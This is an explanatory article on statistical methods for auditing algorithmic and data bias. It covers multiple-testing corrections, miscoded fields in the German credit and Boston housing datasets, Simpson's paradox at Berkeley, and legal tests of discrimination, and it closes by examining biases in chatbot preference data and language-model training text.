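A subgroup below a certain size cannot provide statistically significant evidence of moderate bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this a resolution limit and calculates the lowest refusal rate that would be significant for a subgroup of a given size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes the same analysis. The next table gives the limit for a bank that refuses 20 per cent of applicants overall, first for a single test and then with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 subgroups.

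| People in subgroup | Refusals needed, one test | Refusals needed, 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 (80%) | Impossible |
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 9 (90%) |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 13 (65%) |
| 50 | 16 (32%) | 23 (46%) |
| 1,000 | 222 (22%) | 252 (25%) |

The corrected test would easily flag the harsh branch in the earlier example, which refused 30 of its 50 minority applicants. If the branch had refused 20, twice the normal rate, a single test would flag it but the corrected one would not. For a group of 1,000, the correction makes little difference. Strict correction therefore mainly protects decision-makers from accusations of bias against small groups, which often include people who belong to several minorities at once.

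Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, note that the German credit data contain no single women. All 310 women in the table fall into one category for those who were married, separated or divorced, so the group of "women who were not single" in the rule search was all the women. No statistical method can show from these data how the bank treated single women. Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting more data on such groups and, where this is impossible, having people judge whether similar individuals get similar treatment.

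Ignoring the uncertainty in small groups also causes problems during training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) examines methods that try to equalise a model's results across many subgroups. As the subgroups get smaller, the random error in each measured gap in results becomes larger than the gap itself, and the model fits chance differences in the data. The paper proposes penalising the model mainly for the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. This method does not yet correct for the number of subgroups, and it has been tested on a few hundred subgroups at most.

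If a bank counts as fair until someone proves otherwise, it benefits from having few records on minorities. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) bases its fairness measures on hypothesis tests and reports that these measures encourage developers to gather more data. It favors confidence intervals over Bayesian estimates. Bayesian estimates may be more accurate for small groups, but the paper argues that they don't allow the same statistical and ethical analysis.

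### Trivial gaps in large tables

Very large datasets have the opposite problem, because gaps too small to matter can be statistically significant. If a table contains 30 million applications, half from men and half from women, and about half of them succeed, a gap of 0.1 percentage points is 5.5 standard errors from zero. The p-value is about 4 in 100 million, so the gap would remain significant after correction for a million tests, though few people would call it discrimination.

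An auditor can choose how large a gap to tolerate, then test whether the true gap is larger. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) applied this test to COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used by courts. Among defendants it rated high-risk, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants. At 90 per cent confidence, the difference was at least 2.5 percentage points. This exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, but there is not enough evidence that it exceeds 3. Because the result depends on the tolerance, the auditor should choose it before seeing the data.

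She should also apply the tolerance to subgroups, since a tolerable overall gap can hide a much larger one, as at the harsh branch.

### Audits with guarantees

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a way to calculate margins of error that hold for many groups at once. They designed it for a model's predictions, but it needs only an outcome for each record and a list of groups, so an auditor could also use it on past decisions.

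The method relies on the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample. The computer picks records at random from the table until it has as many as before, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates how much each group's gap has changed and records the largest change, after adjusting for group size. From several hundred repetitions, the auditor estimates how large the worst error is likely to be and widens every group's margin of error to cover it. She can then pick any group after seeing the results and still rely on its margin. This works even for infinitely many possible groups if their definitions are reasonably simple, such as all ranges of age.

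In Cherian and Candès's first version, the margins were too wide to be useful for all but the largest groups. Their second version adjusts for size, so the margins shrink roughly with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, but they are slightly wider for the largest groups than in the first version.

The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations, margins meant to hold for all groups in 90 per cent of trials held in 82 to 84 per cent with 100 records, and in 88 to 91 per cent with 1,600.

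Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for clearing a group than for flagging one, because they consider it worse to declare wrongly that a model treats a group acceptably than to raise a false alarm. They limit the chance of making even one mistake when clearing groups, but when flagging them they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and accept that a certain share of the flags will be wrong. If there are too many possible groups to test, they suggest using a decision tree on half of the data to pick a manageable number, then testing those on the other half.

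They tested this on 6,781 defendants with COMPAS scores, divided into about 50 overlapping groups by race, sex and age. The procedure flagged groups in which the share of non-reoffenders rated as high-risk was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the higher rate mainly to the younger ones. A second search looked for groups in which high-risk ratings were correct less often than average, by more than 5 percentage points. It flagged only three groups: women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

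Tang and colleagues later examined the same data and found a larger shortfall for white women under 25, of at least 15 points at 90 per cent confidence. They also reported a shortfall of at least 12 points for white women over 45, a group with only 27 members. But they calculated the limits for each group separately, without correcting for the number of groups. The result for the younger women is more convincing because Cherian and Candès, who corrected for multiple tests, had also flagged that group but not the older women.

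### Proof or early warning?

How strictly to correct for multiple tests depends on how the finding will be used. A regulator who fines a bank, or a newspaper that accuses it, needs to be fairly sure. An internal auditor who asks a colleague to read 20 files can tolerate more errors. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the false discovery rate in exploratory searches and the chance of any false alarm when the results have to be definitive.

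Tang and colleagues developed separate tests for the two purposes, which they call violation certification and sensitivity screening. In one simulation, they divided 1,000 records into 26 groups, each with an average score that should not exceed 0.25. The scores had a standard deviation of 1. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to both tests, with these results:

| | Strict test | Most sensitive screening test |
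|---|---|---|
| Audits with a false alarm when all true averages were 0 | 0% | 30% |
| Audits with a false alarm when all true averages were 0.25 | 5% | 90% |
| Violations found when half the groups had averages of 0.50 | 19% | 58% |
| Average share of false flags in the same case | 4% | 16% |

With about 38 records per group, the strict test missed four out of five violations. The screening test found three times as many violations as the strict test, and most of its flags were correct. But when no group was over the limit, the screening test raised a false alarm in up to nine out of ten audits.

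Some of those false alarms are unnecessary. Part of the screening score compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about how the group was treated. This part is meant to produce alerts at a fixed rate even when the gap is well within the tolerance. Loosening the strict test's threshold would be a simpler way to find more violations without adding random alerts.

The case for strict correction is strongest when a search covers millions of rules. A million false leads would leave an auditor no time for real ones, and people might stop taking her warnings seriously. But strict correction can also miss real biases, which then continue to harm people, and small groups are the least likely to produce significant evidence. Hämäläinen and Webb, who favour strict methods, point out that significance tests limit only false discoveries, not missed ones, and that some situations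 call for a different balance between the two.

An auditor can look for evidence beyond the records she already has. She could ask the bank why it gave the two older savers a bad rating, or wait for new customers who fit the rule. If the next three people over 52 with large savings and one to four years in their jobs all got a bad rating, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 700, given the average rate of 11 per cent. She would not need to correct for 20 million rules, because this time she would be testing only one.

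## When does a real pattern amount to bias?

A pattern can remain statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests and still have nothing to do with bias. Significance only means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor still has to find out what the fields measure, which people to compare and whether the labels are right. Even after those checks, the difference may be legal.

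### A misread rule about Boston homes

Rass and Dallinger also ran their program on the Boston housing data, a table of 506 districts from the early 1970s that includes each district's median home value. One rule the program produced was "if B is high, then the home value is very low". They describe B as the proportion of Black residents and interpret the rule as a sign of racial discrimination.

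But B is not a proportion. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* gives the formula:

B = 1000 × (share of Black residents − 0.63)²

Harrison and Rubinfeld, who compiled the table to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air, expected a U-shaped relationship between home values and the share of Black residents. They thought values would fall as the share rose from zero, because of white residents' prejudice, and rise again at very high shares, because of discrimination in the housing market. According to Fairlearn, they never explained why they put the turning point at 63 per cent.

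The formula gives the highest values of B to districts with no Black residents. In the version of the table described in R Observatory's *Boston_housing*, B runs from 0.32 to 396.9. Rass and Dallinger divided each field into five evenly spaced categories, so the categories of B peak at roughly these values:

| Category | Value of B at the peak | Share of Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.3 | 61% or 65% |
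| Low | 99 | 31% or 95% |
| Medium | 199 | 18% |
| High | 298 | 8% |
| Very high | 397 | 0% |

The rule is therefore about districts where around one resident in twelve was Black. A district with only Black residents would have a B of 137, which is between "low" and "medium".

The rule could still reflect a real difference between districts with a few Black residents and those with none, but the evidence is weak. Its support is five districts (0.99 per cent), compared with about two expected if B and home values were unrelated. The p-value is 0.0245, but the program could generate about 300 one-condition rules from this table, and about seven of them would have a p-value that low by chance. The rule would fail a Bonferroni correction for just three tests. As with the salary rules, its coefficient is positive, so the rule by itself raises the predicted home value in these districts.

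Fairlearn also objects to the field B because its formula contains an assumption about racial prejudice, and a model trained on B learns to use that assumption when it predicts prices. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, decided to remove the table after users complained in 2020.

### "Women" who were mostly single men

The German credit data, the source of many of the rules discussed earlier, came with a faulty list of codes. The statistician Ulrike Grömping documented the errors in 2019. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's description of the corrected data, *South German Credit* (2019), nobody can recover a customer's sex from the table, because single men share a code with women who were married, separated or divorced.

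An older German code list, University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, gives separate percentages for the two groups, from which one can calculate how many customers were in each:

| Group | Customers | Did not repay as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Women, married, separated or divorced | 106 | 34 (32%) |
| Men, single | 204 | 75 (37%) |
| Women, single | 92 | 25 (27%) |
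| Men, married or widowed | 548 | 146 (27%) |
| Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The first two groups share a code and together make up the 310 "women who were not single" in the rule search by Ruggieri and colleagues, so two-thirds of these "women" were single men. The data also included 92 single women, under a code that the faulty list assigned to men. Balashankar and Lees believed that single women were missing from the data.

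The mistake creates a false gap between the sexes. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports bad loans for 109 of 310 women (35 per cent) and 191 of 690 men (28 per cent). That gap has a p-value of about 0.02, so an auditor might well take it seriously. But the German percentages imply bad loans for 59 of 198 women and 241 of 802 men, which is 30 per cent for both. These counts may be slightly off, because the code list does not mention widowed women.

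The faulty list reverses the two values of the field for foreign workers. Only 37 of the 1,000 customers were foreign workers, and four of them (11 per cent) did not repay as agreed, compared with 296 of the other 963 (31 per cent). An analyst using the list would conclude that foreign workers were almost three times as likely as everyone else to have a bad label, when they were about a third as likely.

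The label records whether customers repaid their loans as agreed, although the rule search treated it as the bank's rating of them. The ninefold lift for older savers therefore reflects two customers who failed to repay as agreed. The table also leaves out applicants who were refused a loan, so it cannot show whether the bank discriminated in its decisions.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that swapping the names of a field's values leaves numerical results unchanged. The number of rules, the computing times and the size of the lifts in the German experiments therefore remain valid tests of the search method. But conclusions about foreign workers are backwards, and the survey calls experiments that extract customers' sex from these data "noisy at best". Researchers still extract it. For example, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) divides the customers into men and women using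 the old categories.

### Missing controls and misleading controls

Once the auditor knows what the fields mean, she has to decide which ones to hold constant. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias occurs when a relevant factor is left out, such as the credit scores missing from the mortgage records, and can make a regression suggest discrimination where there is none. Included-variable bias occurs when the analyst controls for something that should not have affected the decision, which can hide real discrimination.

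A famous example of the second mistake comes from the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). From 1955, the company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. Suppose such a company has 100 white and 100 Black employees and makes these promotions:

| Employees | White, promoted | Black, promoted |
|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
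| Without a diploma | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| All | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The gap disappears among employees with the same education, just as it did at Bank A among applicants with the same savings. Yet the Court ruled against Duke Power, because the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. If savings help to predict whether a customer will repay, Bank A has a defence that Duke Power lacked, though the two tables do not show this difference.

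Controlling for a variable can also hide deliberate discrimination. US lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would show lenders treating Black and white applicants from the same area alike, even though they discriminated by choosing which areas to refuse.

Many fields, such as postcodes, are partly legitimate predictors and partly proxies. The legal scholar Ian Ayres suggested including such fields but limiting their coefficients to a justifiable size. Jung and colleagues object that those limits are hard to determine and defend.

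Gary Becker proposed looking at results, which avoids the choice of controls. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those who get a loan should repay more often than white borrowers. But Jung and colleagues show that this test can fail. Suppose some white applicants have a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the others 50 per cent, while some Black applicants have a 99 per cent chance and the others 50 per cent. A bank that requires at least a 90 per cent chance from every applicant applies the same standard to all, but its Black borrowers will repay more often, so the test would wrongly indicate discrimination against them.

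Their own method, risk-adjusted regression, compares people with the same estimated risk. For loans, it would work as follows:

1. The analyst uses every available field, including race and sex, to estimate each applicant's probability of default.
2. She runs a regression of the bank's decisions on the applicant's group, with this probability as the only control.
3. She calculates how far the result could change if a hidden factor also affected both the risk and the decision.

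In this method, a postcode matters only as far as it helps to predict default. Likewise, an irrelevant diploma would not change the estimated risk. Including race and sex in the first step can prevent errors. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that leaves out sex would overestimate women's risk.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. They estimated how likely each person was to be carrying a weapon, partly from the behaviour that officers had recorded. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. An ordinary regression with all the available controls substantially understated these gaps.

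The method needs a clear measure of success, such as finding a weapon, and that measure is available only for people officers searched. Similarly, a bank doesn't know whether applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known dispute over a control concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel and colleagues studied in 1975. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted 44.2 per cent of the 8,442 men and 34.6 per cent of the 4,321 women who applied in the autumn of 1973.

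The decisions were up to 101 separate departments. Textbooks usually print the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
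| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women had a much lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six departments, as *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) notes. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arose here because about half of the men, but only 7 per cent of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

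If every department had admitted women at the same rate as men, the six departments would have accepted 555 women; they actually accepted 557. But Bhadane and colleagues point out that gaps in different departments can cancel out in such a total. Department A accepted 22 more women than it would have at the men's rate, while C and E accepted 17 and 15 fewer. The difference in A is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but those in C and E could easily be. Bickel and colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by the committees, and even a slight bias in favour of women.

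The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor might influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose 100 men apply to a department and half of them are strong candidates. Fifty women apply, all of them strong, because weaker women did not dare to apply. The department admits 80 per cent of the strong men, 20 per cent of the weak men and 50 per cent of the women. Men and women both have an admission rate of 50 per cent, although strong women do far worse than equally strong men. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises a similar possibility about women who applied to engineering schools in 1973.

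Bhadane and colleagues worked out what admissions figures can reveal when such hidden factors may exist. They use an inequality that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. If sex influences admission only through the choice of department, the following must hold for each department:

a + r ≤ 1

To find a, the analyst calculates what share of all the university's male applicants this department admitted, does the same for women, and takes the larger share. She finds r in the same way from the applicants the department rejected. If a university had only one department, which admitted 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, a and r would both be 0.6. Their sum would be 1.2, so sex must have influenced admission in some other way.

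Every department at Berkeley attracted fewer than half of the men and fewer than half of the women. Both a and r were therefore always below 0.5, and the university would have passed this test no matter how its departments had treated women. Bhadane and colleagues also proved that whenever figures of this kind satisfy the inequality, a process in which sex had no direct effect could have produced them. The Berkeley numbers are thus compatible with fair committees but do not prove that the committees were fair.

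People can object to the overall result even if every committee was impartial. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes Bickel and colleagues, who wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that were generally more crowded and less well funded. Holding the department constant makes sense when judging a committee, which has no control over who applies, but less sense when judging a university that decides how many places each field gets.

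The choice also affects a model trained on these records. If the records include each applicant's sex but not the department, the model will learn that women are less likely to be admitted and may give them lower scores in every department, even department A.

### When the label is wrong

Comparing people with the same risk or qualifications works only if the table records those things correctly. In the COMPAS data, the label is meant to show which defendants reoffended within two years, but it actually shows which ones the police arrested again, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains. Arrests depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, by Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, gives the example of marijuana possession, for which US police arrested Black people at much higher rates although drug use was similar.

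Suppose 40 people in each of two groups of 100 defendants commit another offence. The police catch half of the offenders in one group and three-quarters in the other, so the table contains 20 and 30 reoffenders. A model trained on it will rate the second group as more dangerous. An auditor who compares the predictions with the labels will find that the predictions are accurate. If she compares people with equal risk scores, she will find that courts treat both groups alike, but the scores already reflect the unequal policing, so controlling for them hides the unfairness. The earlier findings about COMPAS, such as its overestimate of older men's risk, also depend on arrests being a good measure of offences.

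Ravishankar and colleagues calculated how this kind of bias passes from data to predictions. If it multiplies the odds of a bad label by Δ, a true probability P becomes

ΔP / (ΔP + 1 − P)

With a true probability of 20 per cent and a Δ of 2, the rate in the data is 33 per cent, and a flexible model with enough data will predict that rate. The researchers proved that a search like Zhang and Neill's will almost certainly find the affected subgroup if the table is large enough. But they assumed that the auditor checks the predictions against unbiased outcomes. If the test records come from the same police force, the predictions will match them and the search will find nothing.

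Biased labels may do more harm than missing records, which have received more attention. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added three kinds of bias to five tabular datasets and two datasets of medical images. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's training records, changed some or all of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made the group easier or harder to recognise from the other fields, for example by adding a field that contained the protected trait plus random noise. They then trained models and tested them on records without the added bias, repeating each experiment ten times.

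Removing records led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while biased labels combined with proxies were far more harmful. An invented example shows why. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women deserve a loan, but the table wrongly labels half of the deserving women as bad risks:

| Training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of the women removed at random, labels correct | 60% | 60% |
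| Half of the women's good labels changed, no proxies | 45% | 45% |
| Half of the women's good labels changed, perfect proxy | 60% | 30% |

If the data contains no proxy for gender, the model cannot distinguish women from men, so the wrong labels lower everyone's predictions, whereas a perfect proxy confines the effect to women.

The result has limits. Ceccon and colleagues changed favourable labels at random, whereas real label bias probably affects some people in a group more than others. Their test sets left out the bias they had added but kept any bias already in the data, and the COMPAS sets record arrests instead of offences. Even where missing records do little harm to a model, they make it harder for an auditor to detect how the model treats a small group.

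An auditor usually needs a second source of information to find biased labels. The marijuana arrests look suspicious only when compared with data on how many people use the drug. At a bank, she could ask several experienced loan officers to judge a sample of old applications again, with names and other signs of the applicant's sex removed.

### Legal tests

Discrimination law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected trait and applying a neutral rule that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. US lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact, and European lawyers call them direct and indirect discrimination. Joint patterns matter most for the second type, because a claimant does not have to prove intent.

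Romei and Ruggieri describe two numerical benchmarks from the United States. The four-fifths rule, mentioned earlier, comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 hiring guidelines. The other comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection. Under that benchmark, a selection is suspect if the number of people chosen from a group is more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection.

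The two benchmarks can give different results. In the first example of 200 loan applications, the bank approved 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.67, well below 0.8. But with 100 approvals and equal numbers of male and female applicants, random selection would give women 50 approvals on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The 40 women approved are only two standard deviations below that average. In the earlier table of 30 million applications, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points, the ratio is 0.998, well above 0.8, but the shortfall is 3.9 standard deviations.

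Both results also depend on which people the court compares. For Berkeley as a whole, the ratio of women's to men's admission rates is 0.78, just under the four-fifths limit. In each of the six largest departments, it is at least 0.86. Romei and Ruggieri prefer the departmental figures and call such a breakdown a well-known defence against allegations of discrimination.

A practice that fails a benchmark may still be lawful. Once the figures suggest a disadvantage, the employer or lender has to justify the practice. The haulage firm could justify requiring driving licences, but Duke Power could not justify requiring diplomas.

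In the United States, disparate impact rests on separate laws for different kinds of decisions, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment and the Fair Housing Act for housing. In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its rules under another law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An auditor therefore has to know what kind of decision her table contains before she can say whether a neutral rule with unequal results is unlawful.

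The EU has no fixed limit like the four-fifths rule. Its Court of Justice expects a substantial disadvantage, according to Romei and Ruggieri, but has not said how large it must be. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) recommends comparing groups within relevant categories, using Berkeley's departments as an example. Someone still has to decide which categories are relevant, which is the same problem as choosing controls.

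Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine training data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Ceccon and colleagues criticise the rules for leaving open how developers should do this in practice. The article also refers back to discrimination law and sets no percentage for deciding whether a gap is acceptable, for example when a developer finds that older women were refused more often than older men.

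## How does the search change when the data is text for a language model?

An auditor can put the fields of a loan table, such as age and savings, straight into rules or a regression. Letters, chat transcripts and web pages have no such fields, so the auditor has to create them by choosing which features to measure and scoring every text on each one. This works for patterns that people can put into words. But experiments since 2025 have shown that a language model can also acquire a preference from number sequences in which no reader can find any sign of that preference.

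### Turning texts into a table

Suppose an employer wants to train a model on 1,000 old job references, each labelled with whether the applicant got an interview. Every reference is friendly, but those for women mostly praise reliability, those for men mostly praise original ideas, and applicants praised for original ideas got more interviews. To find this pattern, an auditor needs a column for each kind of praise.

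If she lists the features herself, she will find only what she already suspects. She could instead show a language model some of the texts and ask it to suggest what distinguishes them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does this with people's choices between chatbot responses, and produces a list of principles that could explain the choices.

Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so the autoencoder replaces them with scores on a set of features. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from these scores. Because only a few features can be active for any one text, each feature tends to match one recognisable idea.

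*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the remaining steps. A regression such as LASSO picks the features that best predict the label. A language model then compares texts that score high on a feature with texts that score zero on it, and describes the difference in a sentence. The researcher can also name fields, such as the applicants' years of experience, to hold constant while the program picks features.

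The references are now a table with a row for each letter and a column for each feature, so the auditor can use the methods described earlier and can add columns for interactions such as "woman and praised for reliability". *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating many features and then running formal statistical tests on them. The tests should use letters that were not used to choose the features.

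Using a language model to score the letters adds a source of error. If the model labels the same sentence "confident" in a man's reference letter and "pushy" in a woman's, it creates a gap that the letters do not contain. The auditor can check for this by swapping the names and pronouns and scoring the letters again.

### What people reward in chatbot responses

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and the chatbot learns to produce responses like the ones people picked. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven such datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

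For each pair, they calculated an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's score is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when response B does.

GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs that scored high on it. To check the description, a smaller model read 300 other pairs and judged which response in each pair fitted the description better. Movva and colleagues kept a feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with its scores after a Bonferroni correction. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 when the researchers used PCA instead of the autoencoder.

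Finally, they ran a logistic regression for each feature to measure how well its score predicted which response people picked. They controlled for the responses' difference in length, because people often favour longer ones. The autoencoder never used people's choices, so it could not pick features to fit them. An analyst who tests all 32 features therefore has to correct for only 32 tests, rather than the millions in a rule search.

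The table below shows some of the features. The third column gives the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, if it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
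| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives no opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, people mostly voted against refusals, even when the other response contained unsafe material. A reviewer could have spotted many of these votes one at a time. The votes against responses that raised sustainability are a better example of a joint pattern. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Each vote was therefore reasonable, but a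 model trained on all of them could learn to avoid the subject even where it matters.

The researchers also looked for differences between groups of raters. In Community Alignment, the effect of mentioning sustainability varied with raters' politics and country, and the effect of writing in paragraphs instead of lists varied with their gender, age and education. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A model trained on the pooled votes would learn the majority's preference, and nobody could tell from any single vote that a group's preference had been overridden.

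Movva and colleagues used a regression to test how well the features alone predicted people's choices. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a language model trained to make the same predictions. The features achieved 93 per cent of the language model's improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5) on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so much of what people rewarded in HH-RLHF remains unexplained. In Community Alignment, some raters had explained their choices. A language model judged that 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. But it also judged that 33 per cent matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random, so its standard for a match was fairly loose.

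As a more practical test, the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest scores for the refusal feature and trained a model to predict preferences on the altered data. Its accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 9 to 46 per cent (guessing would give 25 per cent), and its other abilities hardly changed. The feature had evidently identified the records responsible, which Rass and Dallinger's score for tracing rules back to records could not reliably do.

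The method can only find preferences about features that differ between the two responses. If both responses to every question were equally formal, nobody could tell from the votes whether people like formality. The regressions also control only for length, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from another that often occurs with it. The embeddings leave out the user's request, so the researchers had to read examples to interpret the result for sustainability.

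### Groups and traits in training text

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pre-training. In this text, an auditor can count how often words for a group appear near words for an occupation or trait.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences, of which 100 contain "nurse", 1,000 contain "she" and 2,000 contain "he". If the words were unrelated, "nurse" would appear with "she" in about 10 sentences and with "he" in about 20. If the actual numbers are 40 and 10, "nurse" appears with "she" four times as often as expected and with "he" half as often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the expected count. With base 2, it is 2 for "she" and −1 for "he", a difference of 3. All 40 sentences containing "nurse" and "she" could be unobjectionable when read individually.

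Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether models reproduce such associations. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one stereotyped word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" applied to Italians, and recorded which sentence a model assigned the higher probability. They also calculated the difference in PMI between the two versions in samples of the training text of two models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. When the association was stronger in the text, the models tended to assign a higher relative probability to the stereotyped sentence, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length.

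This correlation was absent before training but significant from the 2,000th training step onwards. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training. Later training, including the stages that teach a model to follow instructions, changed it little.

Filtering the text had inconsistent effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different collections. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests they used, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised one overall score by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Across ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, the same score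 had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce a change of 1.85.

Other studies disagree about how closely models follow the counts. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, found that models amplified the associations between gender and occupation in their pre-training data. But *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that the predictions of a model for medical text often reversed the associations in its data. For instance, the word "refused" was more common in the texts about Black patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for them. The counts and the predictions had opposite directions in seven of 12 comparisons, about what one would expect if they were unrelated.

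Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, also warn about the later stages of training. They asked four successive versions of the OLMo 3 model for stories about people in 15 occupations, whose gender the prompts did not state. Each stage after pre-training made female characters more common. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.1 times those in the pre-trained model, an increase that would raise a 50 per cent share to 76 per cent.

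The first of these stages used about 2.1 million examples of requests and responses. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither count explains the shift. The pattern may be diluted, as with the harsh branch in the earlier example. The counts cover every mention of an occupation, but the examples that matter most may be the few in which a response invents a character.

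Comparing many models can reveal shared patterns but not where they come from. *StereoTales* (2026) examined stories from 23 models by ten developers and found that a quarter of the harmful stereotypes appeared in at least half of the models. The study suggests that the models inherited these stereotypes from similar pre-training data and later training, but the overlap alone cannot separate the two causes.

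### Facts scattered over many documents

A language model can combine information from documents that have no sentence in common, whereas word counts can only find patterns in words that appear near each other. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on roughly 25,000 statements about five cities with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave only the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, but several distances together fix its position. After training, the model could often say which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without seeing the distances again.

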